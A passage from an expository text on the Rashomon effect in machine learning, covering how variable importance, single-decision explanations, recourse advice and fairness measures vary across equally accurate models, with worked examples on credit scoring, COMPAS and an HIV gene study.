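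A simpler solution is to use a fully interpretable model, which gives everyone a readable decision. On tabular data, a hybrid model is worth considering only if the developer has tried a fully interpretable one and found a real loss of accuracy. A developer who uses a hybrid should set a minimum for overall coverage as well as a maximum for the disparity between groups, because a model can reduce the disparity by giving fewer readable decisions to the group that had more.

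## Measuring which variables matter across all the good models

A readable model shows which variables it uses, but not whether another good model could do without them. That question matters to a scientist looking for genes linked to a disease, or to a bank deciding whether to keep paying for an outside credit score. Analysts usually fit one accurate model, rank its variables by importance, and report the ranking as a finding about the data. The credit table showed that the ranking for the FICO data depends on the method. Rudin and colleagues warn that a variable one model uses heavily may not be important to every good model.

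### Permutation importance and a duplicated variable

The credit table used permutation importance, which Fisher and colleagues call model reliance:

reliance = loss with the variable shuffled / loss on the original data

Some researchers subtract the losses instead of dividing them, so 0 rather than 1 means no reliance. The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so Fisher and colleagues average over every way of giving one person another person's value.

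Suppose y = x + noise, where x has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5. The data contain x twice, as x₁ and x₂, much as a file might record a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Every model of the form

prediction = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

predicts x, so they all have the same average squared error, 0.5. After shuffling, each person has somebody else's value x₁′, and the error becomes w(x − x₁′) + noise. The difference between two people's values has variance 2, so the loss is 0.5 + 2w² and

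reliance on x₁ = (0.5 + 2w²) / 0.5 = 1 + 4w².

For weights between 0 and 1, the reliance ranges from 1 to 5. An analyst who happens to fit w = 1 would report that x₁ is crucial and x₂ is useless, while one who fits w = 0 would report the reverse. More data would not resolve their disagreement, because the models make identical predictions on every real record.

Another common method is to remove a variable, retrain the model and compare the losses. Here, removing either x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't increase the loss, because the other contains the same information. An analyst could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Shuffling both columns together gives a reliance of 5 for every w, so the information they share is important, and only how a model splits it between them is arbitrary.

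Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which shuffles x₁ only among people with the same values of the other variables. It measures what x₁ adds to the other variables, so in this example it is 1 for every w. It avoids the impossible records that ordinary shuffling can create, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. But with many variables, few people match exactly, so the analyst has to predict x₁ from the other variables and shuffle only the prediction errors. This works if those errors do not depend on the other variables.

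### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues report the smallest and largest reliance on each variable among all the good models, instead of picking one value of w. They call this range model class reliance. For both x₁ and x₂, it is 1 to 5.

If an algorithm can list the good models, the analyst can measure each one. Models with continuous weights need a different method. To find the lower end, Fisher and colleagues choose a number γ and find the model in the class that minimises

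shuffled loss + γ × original loss.

If the minimum is m, every model's shuffled loss is at least m − γ × its original loss, so its reliance is at least m / (original loss) − γ. A good model's loss can't exceed the limit, so if m is not negative, its reliance is at least m / limit − γ. With γ = 1, a minimum of 2 and a limit of 0.5, no good model can have a reliance below 3. The program tries different values of γ to get the tightest bound. This is often no harder than ordinary training on reweighted data. The upper end of the range can be harder to find. Fisher and colleagues solved for both ends in linear and kernel regression but left neural networks as an open problem.

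The range of reliance in a sample can differ from the range in the whole population. Fisher and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest reliance in the population is no higher than the largest in the sample after two allowances. The first widens the tolerance, using the earlier formula for good models that miss the limit by chance, but with ln(3/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The second adds a margin for error in measuring reliance. A matching result bounds the smallest reliance, and both allowances shrink towards zero as n grows. But with right-or-wrong loss, 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the first allowance widens the tolerance by nine percentage points.

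Fisher and colleagues consider the resulting intervals too wide to be practical, so they compute the range on many bootstrap samples and take a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends.

### What the COMPAS score could depend on

The formula behind the COMPAS risk score is secret, but public records from Broward County, Florida, include individual defendants' scores. Fisher and colleagues asked how much a model that closely predicts the violent recidivism score can rely on race and sex. They used the records of 3,373 defendants and a flexible class of kernel regressions, which predict from a person's similarity to reference cases. They set up the model class with 500 of the records and used the rest to measure reliance on race and sex, with a tolerance of 10% of the loss.

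| Variables shuffled together | Reference model | Range across good models | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

All the good models rely more on the other three variables than any of them relies on race and sex. The bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, so this ordering is likely but not certain. Some good models ignore race and sex, while others rely on them modestly, and the data cannot show which kind COMPAS resembles.

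Applying the ranges to COMPAS also requires an assumption that outsiders can't check. The class must contain a good model that relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded proxies for them. Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption in simulations by fitting straight-line models to increasingly curved relationships. With moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true reliance at least 95% of the time, while an ordinary bootstrap of single models began to fail. With stronger curvature, both methods failed, and larger samples generally made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The extra protection made the intervals two to four times as wide as the bootstrap's.

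Low reliance on race would not show that the score is fair, either. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions can be a proxy for race where police arrest some groups disproportionately often.

### Variable importance clouds

A range describes one variable at a time. In the duplicated-variable example, x₁ and x₂ can each have a reliance of 1, but the ranges don't show whether both can in the same good model. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) keeps the variables together by plotting each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each variable. The set of points is the variable importance cloud. In the example, it is a curve that runs from (5, 1) through (2, 2) to (1, 5) and never comes near (1, 1), so no good model can ignore both variables.

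When there are more than two variables, Dong and Rudin draw a separate diagram for each pair. If the edge of the cloud slopes downwards, models on that edge can rely less on one variable only by relying more on the other.

They tried this on 7,214 Broward County defendants, using six yes-or-no variables to predict who would reoffend within two years. Among the good logistic regressions, the highest reliance was about 1.13 on having a prior offence and about 1.05 on race. Some good models did not rely on race, and a few did not rely on prior offences. Models that relied less on prior offences tended to rely more on race. Reliance on prior offences could be reduced without increasing reliance on age, but at the edge of the cloud, reducing it required more reliance on race.

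Dong and Rudin use the result to criticise the news organisation ProPublica, which had fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Their general objection is sound, since another good model might not use race. But the models in their experiment predict reoffending rather than the COMPAS score, so the experiment provides little evidence about how COMPAS works. The analysis by Fisher and colleagues is more relevant to that dispute.

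### What a range allows an analyst to conclude

Dong and Rudin's second data set comes from a survey that asked people whether they would accept various coupons while driving. The ranges below are for logistic regressions that predict who accepts a coupon for a coffee shop.

| Variable | Smallest reliance | Largest reliance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 | Every good model needs it |
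| Has no urgent destination | 1.06 | 1.16 | Every good model uses it to some extent |
| Coupon expires in one day | 1.00 | 1.06 | Some good models use it and others do not |
| Male | 1.00 | 1.01 | No good model uses it much |
| Sunny weather | 1.00 | 1.00 | No good model uses it |

If the smallest reliance is well above 1, the developer can't drop the variable without losing accuracy and should measure it carefully. If the largest is close to 1, the developer can drop it with little loss of accuracy.

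A range that starts at 1 and goes much higher means the variable is optional. The developer may drop it because it is expensive, unreliable or objectionable, but should then recompute the other ranges, since dropping one optional variable can make another essential. In the duplicated-variable example, reliance on x₂ can be anywhere from 1 to 5 while x₁ is available, but is exactly 5 once x₁ is removed.

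The cloud also helps with variables that a developer distrusts but can't drop. The survey did not put anyone in a real hurry, so the answers about urgent destinations may be unreliable. The best logistic regression had a reliance of 1.10 on the urgent-destination variable. Dong and Rudin found another good model with a reliance of 1.06. Its loss was about 3% higher, and it relied slightly more on several other variables.

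### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The range of a variable's importance across good models can change greatly from one sample to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a data set of 124 records. The number of good trees varied from ten to over 10,000 across the samples. They measured importance as a difference in loss, so 0 means no reliance. The range for one variable was −0.10 to 0.33 in one sample, which makes the variable look optional, and 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which makes it look essential.

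Their method, RID for short, combines the results from many samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data.
2. Find all the good models for that sample.
3. Measure the variable's importance to each of them.
4. For every possible value k, calculate the share of these models in which the importance is at most k.
5. Repeat for many samples and average the shares.

In symbols, with B samples,

RID(k) = (1/B) Σ_b (share of good models in sample b with importance at most k).

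Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose one sample has 10 good models and two do not rely on the variable, while another has 10,000 and 6,000 do not. RID(0) is the average of 20% and 60%, or 40%. Counting all the models together would give about 60%, because nearly all of them come from the second sample.

Estimating RID(k) to within t, with probability at least 1 − δ, requires ln(2/δ) / (2t²) bootstrap samples. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738 samples. The formula covers only the error from using a limited number of bootstrap samples.

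To connect the result to the process that produced the data, Donnelly and colleagues must also assume that a model class close to the true process in loss is also close in variable importance. They prove that this can hold for linear and additive models. It fails in the duplicated-variable example. If only x₁ affects y, all the models still match the true process in loss, but their reliance on x₁ ranges from 1 to 5. RID would then describe the good models correctly but would not show which column matters.

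Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated processes whose relevant variables they knew. RID and four of the other methods, including a version of the importance cloud, separated the relevant from the irrelevant variables perfectly. The methods differed more in estimating how important each variable was. The researchers calculated an interval for each variable's importance from one training set and checked it against the true model's importance on 500 new data sets. RID's intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time, while each of the other methods missed almost every time for at least one variable.

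RID was also more stable across data sets. For each process, the researchers generated 50 data sets and compared the resulting intervals, using a similarity score of 1 for identical intervals and 0 for intervals that do not overlap. On the noisy processes, RID had a median similarity of 0.69, while model class reliance and the clouds were both below 0.55.

### A gene study

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes associated with high HIV activity in infected human cells. From 74,031 cells, they took the 7,307 with a high viral load and an equal number with a low one. They kept the 100 most predictive variables, listed the good sparse trees for 738 bootstrap samples and calculated RID for each variable.

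The gene LINC00486 ranked first, and on average 78.4% of the good trees in a sample relied on it. The researchers found no earlier work linking it to HIV, although there is evidence that it activates a protein complex known to regulate the virus. RID also highlighted three genes with known links to HIV, which gives some reason to trust the ranking.

Model class reliance would not have singled out LINC00486, because the gene's range included 0 in 96.2% of the samples. Donnelly and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the range. RID shows that most good trees rely on the gene, which is a good reason to study it. But Donnelly and colleagues go too far when they say RID provides strong evidence that good models need the gene, because in nearly every sample at least one good tree could do without it.

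The 78.4% also depends on giving every good tree in a sample equal weight. If one way of using a gene has thousands of minor variants, each variant counts separately. The cells came from only two donors, so resampling the cells cannot show how the result would vary among other people.

### Allowing for variables that nobody recorded

All these methods can give misleading results if the data lack an important variable. FICO's data, for example, do not include income. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) shows how much missing variables can change the conclusions. The percentage of a customer's accounts with a balance seemed important for predicting default when it was the only input, but after the researchers added other variables, the range of its importance included zero.

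UNIVERSE, their method, puts limits on a variable's importance to the best possible model, which would also use the missing information. Suppose the missing variable is whether income is high or low. The ideal model then consists of two sub-models, one for each income level, which use only recorded variables. The analyst doesn't know these sub-models but can try to find a set of models that contains them both. This requires three assumptions:

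- The model class contains every sub-model.
- No sub-model has a loss above a stated limit when applied to the whole population. A low limit expresses the belief that the data already contain most of the useful information.
- A sub-model's importance for the variable differs by at most τ between the people it describes and everyone else.

UNIVERSE collects every model whose loss is below the limit, finds the smallest and largest importance among them, and widens that range by τ at each end. It also allows for sampling error in the losses and importances, and for the leaf penalty that tree-listing programs need. For right-or-wrong loss, the allowance for sampling error in the losses is √(ln(C/δ)/(2n)), where C is at least the number of models within the limit. With C = 10,000, n = 10,000 records and δ = 10%, this allowance is 2.4 percentage points.

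Donnelly and colleagues illustrate τ with two variables, x₁ and x₂, that are each evenly split between 0 and 1, and a hidden type. For people of one type, who make up half the total, the outcome always equals x₁. For the rest, it equals x₁ when x₂ is 0 and the opposite of x₁ when x₂ is 1. Somebody who also knew each person's type could predict every outcome, and shuffling x₁ would make half of those predictions wrong, so the true importance of x₁ is 0.5.

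Without the types, the lowest possible error rate is 25%. Four models achieve it, and shuffling x₁ raises the error rate of each to 50%. The range across the best models is therefore the single value 0.25, which is wrong. The sub-model "predict x₁" has an importance of 0.5 in the first half of the population and 0 in the second, so τ is 0.5. The corrected interval, from −0.25 to 0.75, contains the true value, but it also contains zero, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the importance of x₁.

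The researchers tested the method on four data sets, about recidivism, student dropout, credit and wine. They split each into two parts, fitted a separate tree to each part and replaced the real outcomes with that tree's predictions. They then hid which part each record belonged to, so the true model was known but a variable was missing. In all four data sets, the full method's intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target, but leaving out any of the corrections could push the rate below 80%. The researchers gave the method the correct loss limit and τ, so the tests confirm that the bounds work when the assumptions are right but don't show whether analysts can choose realistic values.

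On the FICO data, every good sparse tree relied on the external risk estimate. The best tree had an error rate of 29%. With τ set to zero, the lower limit for the estimate's importance reached zero once the loss limit rose to 32%. The data therefore can't rule out a missing variable that would make the estimate unnecessary. Donnelly and colleagues go further than this result supports when they conclude that other, more understandable variables could easily replace the estimate. A bank would still have to find such a variable and test it.

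### How the tolerance and the model class change the answer

Raising the tolerance can widen the range of reliance but never narrow it. Suppose the data contain x only once, and the best model has a loss of 0.5 and a reliance on x of 5. If the analyst accepts losses up to 0.55, models that multiply x by slightly more or less than 1 also qualify, and the range becomes about 3.8 to 5.4. A model that ignores x qualifies only when the accepted loss reaches 1.5, three times the lowest loss. Fisher and colleagues' program calculates limits on reliance for every level of loss, so an analyst can report the loss at which models that ignore a variable start to qualify. This is more informative than a range at one tolerance, and it lets readers apply their own.

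A fairly small set of models can sometimes give a good idea of the overall ranking of variables. Arslan and colleagues ranked variables by how much the trees' scores worsened without each one. They compared the rankings from the single best tree and from the best 100 trees with a ranking from at least 10,000 good trees, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The single best tree scored at least 0.7 on only five data sets, while the best 100 trees did so on 17. The best 100 can still miss a rare good tree that does without an important variable, so this is better evidence about a variable's typical importance than about its highest and lowest importance among good trees.

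The model class can matter even more. If the duplicated-variable class allows any weights, 2x₁ − x₂ also matches x perfectly, and its reliance on x₁ is 17. Larger weights give higher values, so the range has no upper end unless the class limits the weights. The same issue affects the COMPAS analysis. No model in the class, good or bad, had a reliance above 3.61 on age, prior offences and felony charge, but COMPAS itself could rely on them more.

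A variable's importance can also depend on the kind of model. In Dong and Rudin's recidivism data, for logistic regressions, sex was the least important of the four variables they plotted, but for trees it was more important than age. Every good sparse tree for the FICO data relied on the external risk estimate, but the two-layer additive model hardly used it and was more accurate. A claim that a variable is essential should therefore name the class of models it covers.

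### Importance for prediction and causal effect

A variable can help predict an outcome without causing it, as asthma probably did for survival in the pneumonia data. Fisher and colleagues prefer the word "reliance" to "importance" partly because they want to describe what models use to predict.

They do prove an exact link to causal effects for a yes-or-no treatment. It applies to the model that gives the true average outcome for each combination of treatment and background variables. Among people with the same background, treatment must be as good as random, and everyone must have some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. If the treatment changes everybody's outcome by d, a share p of people receive it, and the unexplained variance is σ², the reliance under squared error is

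1 + 2p(1 − p)d² / σ².

Even under ideal conditions, reliance does not measure the average effect of a treatment. With d = 2 and σ² = 1, the reliance is 3 if half the people receive the treatment but only 1.08 if 1% do, although the causal effect is the same in both cases. Reliance can also be high when the average effect is zero, if the treatment helps some people and harms others.

UNIVERSE deals with part of the problem because it allows for missing variables. Donnelly (2026), in *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, describes UNIVERSE's bounds as showing which variables could plausibly drive the process behind the data, but "drive" should not be read as "cause". A fever helps to predict flu no matter how many other variables a doctor records, but lowering the fever does not cure the infection.

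The gene study uses importance more defensibly, to suggest candidates for experiments. Laboratory tests of a gene's function are slow and cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor. RID gave most of the 100 variables very low importance, and Donnelly and colleagues propose the remaining genes for experiments that can test whether changing a gene's activity changes the virus's activity.

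## Explaining one decision when good models disagree

People denied a loan usually want to know why, and what would change the decision. They can't learn either from variable importance measured over a whole data set, because a variable that matters on average may have played no part in their case. Good models can also reject the same person for different reasons.

### One applicant, two models

Suppose an applicant uses 80% of her credit limit and has three late payments from the past two years. A typical approved applicant uses 40% and has one late payment. The lender has two equally accurate models, and each approves anyone who scores at least 50:

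Model A: score = 100 − balance − 5 × late payments

Model B: score = 100 − 0.25 × balance − 20 × late payments

The balance is the percentage of the limit in use. She scores 5 under Model A and 20 under Model B, so both reject her.

A feature attribution divides the difference between her score and a reference score among the variables. Here the reference is the typical approved applicant's score, and hers is 50 points lower in both models. In Model A, the balance accounts for 40 of those points and the late payments for 10. In Model B, the balance accounts for 10 and the late payments for 40.

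A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse the decision. Under Model A, she could cut her balance to 35%. Under Model B, even a balance of zero would give her only 40 points, but waiting until two late payments drop out of the two-year window would give her 60. Neither change works under the other model. If the lender replaces Model A with Model B while she is paying down her cards, she can follow the advice exactly and still be rejected.

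In most complex models, the effect of one variable depends on the values of others, so an attribution method has to divide up joint effects. SHAP, the most popular method, switches the variables from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. If a score falls by 30 points only when someone has both a high balance and late payments, SHAP assigns 15 points to each. LIME instead fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for cases similar to the applicant's.

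In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and applied SHAP to five accurate models. All five ranked credit inquiries and length of history first and second. Their rankings conflicted only where two variables were nearly tied. In the formula, credit utilisation contributes slightly more than delinquencies on average (25 points against 24), but one neural network reversed that order, with 22.6 points for utilisation and 25.4 for delinquencies.

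### Reporting only what good models agree on

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) reports a statement about an explanation only if it holds for every good model. The statements cover whether the prediction is above or below the reference, whether each variable raises or lowers the prediction, and which of two variables has the larger effect. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Both variables lower the applicant's score in models A and B, but the two models differ on which variable has the larger effect, so the partial order would include both variables without ranking them.

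With additive models and squared loss, this check does not require a list of models. The good weights fill an ellipsoid, and each attribution is a weighted sum of them, a·w. Its lowest and highest values across the good models are

a·w* ± √(ε aᵀA⁻¹a),

where w* is the best set of weights and A describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. If both values are positive, all the good models agree that the variable raises the prediction. Laberge and colleagues have similar methods for kernel regressions and random forests.

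A statement is removed if even one model disagrees with it. Requiring all the models to agree avoids the contradictions that majority votes can produce. Suppose three models rank the variables age–debt–income, debt–income–age and income–age–debt. Two of the three put age above debt, two put debt above income, and two put income above age.

The researchers revisited two defendants whom ProPublica had compared. One was a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a COMPAS score of 6, and the other was a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences and a score of 3. In the best model for predicting COMPAS scores, race contributed to the gap. Among models with up to 2% more loss, race had the opposite effect in some, but age remained the largest contributor in all of them. We can infer little about COMPAS itself from this result, because COMPAS uses 137 factors and these models used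 seven.

Agreement can also look stronger than it is when the models are alike. In a study of income predictions, sex had almost no effect on one woman's low prediction in any of the random forests. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use such a finding in court. But each forest contained at least 798 trees from the same set of 1,000, so any two forests had at least 596 trees in common. Other variables, such as marital status, can also carry information about sex.

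A higher tolerance leaves fewer statements. In the income study, 54% of the possible statements remained. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting this share against the tolerance to help choose a value. It seems safer to decide on an acceptable loss first and then report the statements that remain, even if there are few.

More data can reduce the disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found on five data sets that the SHAP explanations of good models gradually converged as the training sample grew. With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied too much to support reliable conclusions.

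### Finding good models with different explanations

Checking for agreement works only if the models are varied enough to reveal disagreement. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (2026), Li, Barnard and Deng present a sampler meant to work with any reference model and loss function, and to return a small set of good models with diverse attributions. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) pointed out that the field lacked quantitative comparisons of sampling methods.

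The sampler uses ε-subgradients, which are slopes with some slack. A vector g is an ε-subgradient of the loss L at a model w if, for every other model v,

L(v) ≥ L(w) + g·(v − w) − ε.

If g = 0 satisfies this condition, no model has a loss more than ε below that of w, so w is a good model.

On a synthetic problem and five real data sets, the sampler found a range of attributions at least as wide as exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS did, with up to about 100 times fewer models. This makes it useful for finding counterexamples to a claimed consensus. It is less useful for judging how common an explanation is, because ten models chosen for their diversity might split evenly over a variable's effect even if 99% of all good models agree.

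### Testing the explanation method

Two explanations can differ because the models work differently or because the explanation method is unreliable. Spieker and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on their 16 good housing models and 27 good wine models. They changed the inputs and checked whether the predictions moved as the explanations implied, which they could do without knowing the correct explanation. The table shows how often each expectation failed.

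| Expectation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top variable moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top variable, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top variables, each model is more sensitive than the other to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
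| Changing a variable with almost no attribution has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two variables are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

When SHAP gave two models different top variables, the models' actual sensitivities usually did not show the same difference. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences often come from the explanation method. LIME gave all the wine models the same top variable in nearly every case, which might reflect real agreement or hide differences between the models.

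An explanation can fail a test and still be correct. In Model A, an applicant's 40% balance correctly gets an attribution of zero because it equals the reference. Raising the balance would still lower her score, so this correct attribution would fail the fourth test. The tests are better for deciding which models and explanations to examine more closely than for certifying them.

### Choosing the model with the best explanations

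A lender can also deploy the good model whose decisions are easiest to explain. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the sparse explanation value, the smallest number of variables that must change to their reference values to reverse a decision. For the applicant above, the value is 1 under Model B, because reducing her late payments to one is enough. It is 2 under Model A, because changing only her balance, to 40%, gives her just 45 points.

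By this measure, Model B has the better explanation, although only Model A lets her do something about her rejection now. Sun and colleagues also define a version that excludes variables people cannot change, such as age.

*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) adds that the suggested values should be close to the person's own and typical of people who get the other decision. Its example of an unrealistic suggestion is telling a 21-year-old with three years of credit history that 15 years would be enough, which would mean having had credit since the age of six.

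To find a model with sparse explanations, they list the good trees with TreeFARMS, calculate each tree's average value over the people with the unfavourable prediction, and pick the tree with the lowest average. The search achieved an average of 1.00, the lowest possible, without losing performance. Searching may help little, though, because other trees of similar accuracy also had low values. In a tree, changing one answer is enough to get an applicant approved whenever a question on their path would lead directly to approval if answered the other way.

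Their FICO example shows that a short explanation can fail to give useful advice. With the average low-risk customer as the reference, the explanation for one applicant changes three variables. The tree-based explanation changes only one, raising the share of accounts that were never delinquent from 90% to 100%. This gives a clear reason for the rejection, but the applicant can't undo a past delinquency. A lender that wants to advise applicants should apply the restricted measure before comparing models.

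### Giving advice that works under many models

Recourse is advice that people can act on to get a better decision. The applicant above would get exactly 50 points from both models if she cut her balance to 40% and one late payment dropped out of the window. Reaching that score under both models protects her if the lender switches models, but under Model A alone she would not have had to wait for the late payment to drop out.

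Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, searches for one change that satisfies every model in a chosen set, within a limit on how much a person can change:

1. Give all the models equal weight.
2. Find the affordable change with the lowest weighted loss, where the loss is high if a model gives a low probability of approval.
3. Multiply each model's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η sets the step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
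4. Repeat, so that later rounds concentrate on the models that are hardest to satisfy.

For losses between 0 and 1, n models and T rounds, the gap from the best possible result is at most 2√(ln n / T), plus any error in the second step. With 24 models and 200 rounds, the formula gives about 0.25, which is a loose guarantee. The guarantee applies to a single piece of advice only if the loss is convex; otherwise, it applies to a random choice among the rounds' answers. In practice, across all but one of the data sets, 132 of 135 settings had the same success rate after 200 rounds as after 1,000.

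On German credit data, Jabbari tested how many applicants could satisfy 24 linear models with changes of up to two standard deviations in total. On average, 92.5% could satisfy a given model. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model with a different change for each, and 57.2% could satisfy them all with one common change. Most of the drop therefore came from a few models that were hard to satisfy, rather than from models that required conflicting changes. The algorithm found a common change for 57.1% of applicants, and for 99.7% when the limit was five standard deviations.

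Advice can still fail under a model outside the set. On another credit data set, the advice worked under all 24 linear models for every applicant tested, but it never worked under all of another 50 good models. *ElliCE* (2026) covers an ellipsoid of good models instead of a list, and its advice worked under all 50 for 99% of applicants. However, Jabbari's method did at least as well on the extra models in four of the six data sets. Some groups also find it harder to follow common advice. On COMPAS, the difference in success between men and women rose from 7.0 to 16.5 points when the limit on changes doubled.

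A lender may instead combine several models for each decision. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) treats the models and their counterfactuals as arguments that can support or attack one another. The method looks for a compatible group of models and counterfactuals, and can account for the lender's preferences among models.

### Making the lender share the burden

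Robust advice, which remains valid when the model changes, can require people to become more like the majority. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, advice is more likely to be robust when it leads to a region where favourable outcomes are more dominant in the data. Such regions usually reflect majority behaviour. In experiments on 36 fairness data sets, more robust advice generally went with larger differences between groups in the burden of rejection and recourse.

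They propose that the lender train several models at each update and choose one under which the earlier advice still works. If the advice works under a share p of good models, the chance that it works under at least one of k independently drawn models is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 and three models, the chance that at least one model keeps an applicant's advice valid rises from 50% to 87.5%. The formula covers one applicant, but the lender has to use the same model for everyone. If 20 applicants each had an independent 50% chance, a given model would have about a one-in-a-million chance of working for all of them. Ganesh and colleagues therefore choose the model that keeps the advice valid for the most people. Choosing among 10 or 100 models helped in their experiments, but some advice still failed. A lender could also promise to approve anyone who follows its advice within a set period.

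### Explaining the model in use

If the lender used Model A, it should tell the applicant that her balance was the main reason for the rejection. The models agree only that both variables count against her, which is vaguer, and in other cases a consensus could leave out a variable that decided the outcome. But the main reason under Model A is not a general fact about borrowers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns that a post hoc explanation of one good model is only one of many accounts consistent with the data. A lender can give the reasons from the model it used and say which also hold in other good models.

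The distinction also matters for explanations written by language models. Li generates a set of explanations in words and revises them according to how well they help predict outcomes. This is a sensible way to choose an explanation of the data, but one that predicts repayment better than the lender's model could be a worse description of why that model rejected someone.

Models that agree with each other can still be wrong about the world. They could all have learned the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Similarly, if a high balance lowers the applicant's score in every model, that does not show that paying it off would make the applicant more likely to repay a new loan.

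A firm can also choose which good model to explain so that the explanation is flattering, much as it can select flattering fairness results. In the COMPAS example, someone who wanted to deny that race mattered could present a good model in which being Black lowered the younger man's predicted score. That explanation would at least describe the firm's future decisions if the firm then deployed the model, but it would be misleading if the firm kept using another one. An auditor should check that the explanation comes from the model that made the decision, and that the firm fixed the explanation method and reference point in advance.

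Interpretable models avoid some of these problems. Laberge and colleagues show that SHAP and a common gradient-based method give identical attributions for an additive model when both use the whole data set as the reference. Anyone can also use simple arithmetic to check the reasons given by Models A and B. But the two models still disagree, so the lender cannot choose between them on readability alone.

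In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) argue that ambiguous explanations come from the problem rather than the type of model. They trained models to explain the actions of cars in driving scenes and found that explanations differed substantially among 100 boosted-tree models and also among 32 neural networks. They call the boosted trees interpretable but used SHAP to explain them, so the study does not test models small enough for a person to read.

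## Choosing a fairer model

A lender can explain every refusal clearly and still refuse one group far more often than another. Among models that predict default about equally well, some may approve the two groups at much closer rates than others. The lender has to choose a measure of fairness before looking for such a model, because different measures can favour different models.

### Two measures that can conflict

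Selection-rate disparity, as before, is the difference between two groups' approval rates. A disparity of zero is called statistical parity.

Among people who would repay, the false-negative gap is the difference between the groups in the share whom the lender refuses. A gap of zero is called equal opportunity.

Suppose there are two groups of 500 applicants each. In group 1, 300 people would repay, and in group 2, 200 would. The groups' base rates, the shares who would repay, are therefore 0.6 and 0.4. A lender who could foresee every outcome would approve exactly the 500 people who would repay. The false-negative gap would then be zero, but the selection-rate disparity would be 20 percentage points.

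The lender could remove the disparity by refusing 100 good borrowers in group 1, but would then turn away a third of the good borrowers in that group and none in the other. It could instead approve 100 people in group 2 who will default. That would keep the false-negative gap at zero, but give loans to a third of group 2's defaulters and none of group 1's.

Selection-rate disparity is easier to measure, because the lender knows whom it approved. The false-negative gap also depends on whether the people the lender refused would have repaid, which it never finds out.

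### When accuracy requires a disparity

A lender may argue that an accurate model must have some disparity if the groups repay at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is true. They define a model's utility as

U = TPR − λ × FPR,

where TPR is the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, FPR is the share of defaulters whom it approves, and λ sets how much the second kind of decision counts. Group 1 is the group with the higher base rate. Their theorem is that a zero-disparity rule with at least the present model's utility exists exactly when the present utility is no higher than

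U* = 1 − min( n₁/n₊ , λn₂/n₋ ) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of good borrowers and defaulters, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. In the example, with λ = 1, both ratios are 500/500 and the base rates differ by 0.2, so U* is 0.8.

The proof starts from the rule with perfect foresight, which has a utility of 1 and a disparity of 20 points. Refusing one good borrower in group 1 or approving one defaulter in group 2 lowers the utility by 0.002 and the disparity by 0.2 points. Any other change to this rule makes both worse. The lender therefore needs 100 changes to remove the disparity, which leaves a utility of 0.8. If the present model's utility is 0.8 or less, the new rule is at least as useful. If it is 0.9, the lender can make only 50 changes without falling below that utility, and the lowest possible disparity is 10 points.

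In this population, a utility of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90%. A model with 73% accuracy, like the best models for the FICO credit data, would have a utility of only 0.46. There is even more room when the group with the lower base rate is small. With 900 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2, approving 20 more people in group 2 is enough, and U* rises to about 0.95.

However, the theorem covers all decision rules, including rules that nobody could learn from the data. To build the zero-disparity rule, the lender would have to know who will default. Suppose it records only whether each applicant has ever paid late, and 70% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 never have. The lender approves everyone without a late payment, which gives a disparity of 20 points and, say, a utility of 0.4.

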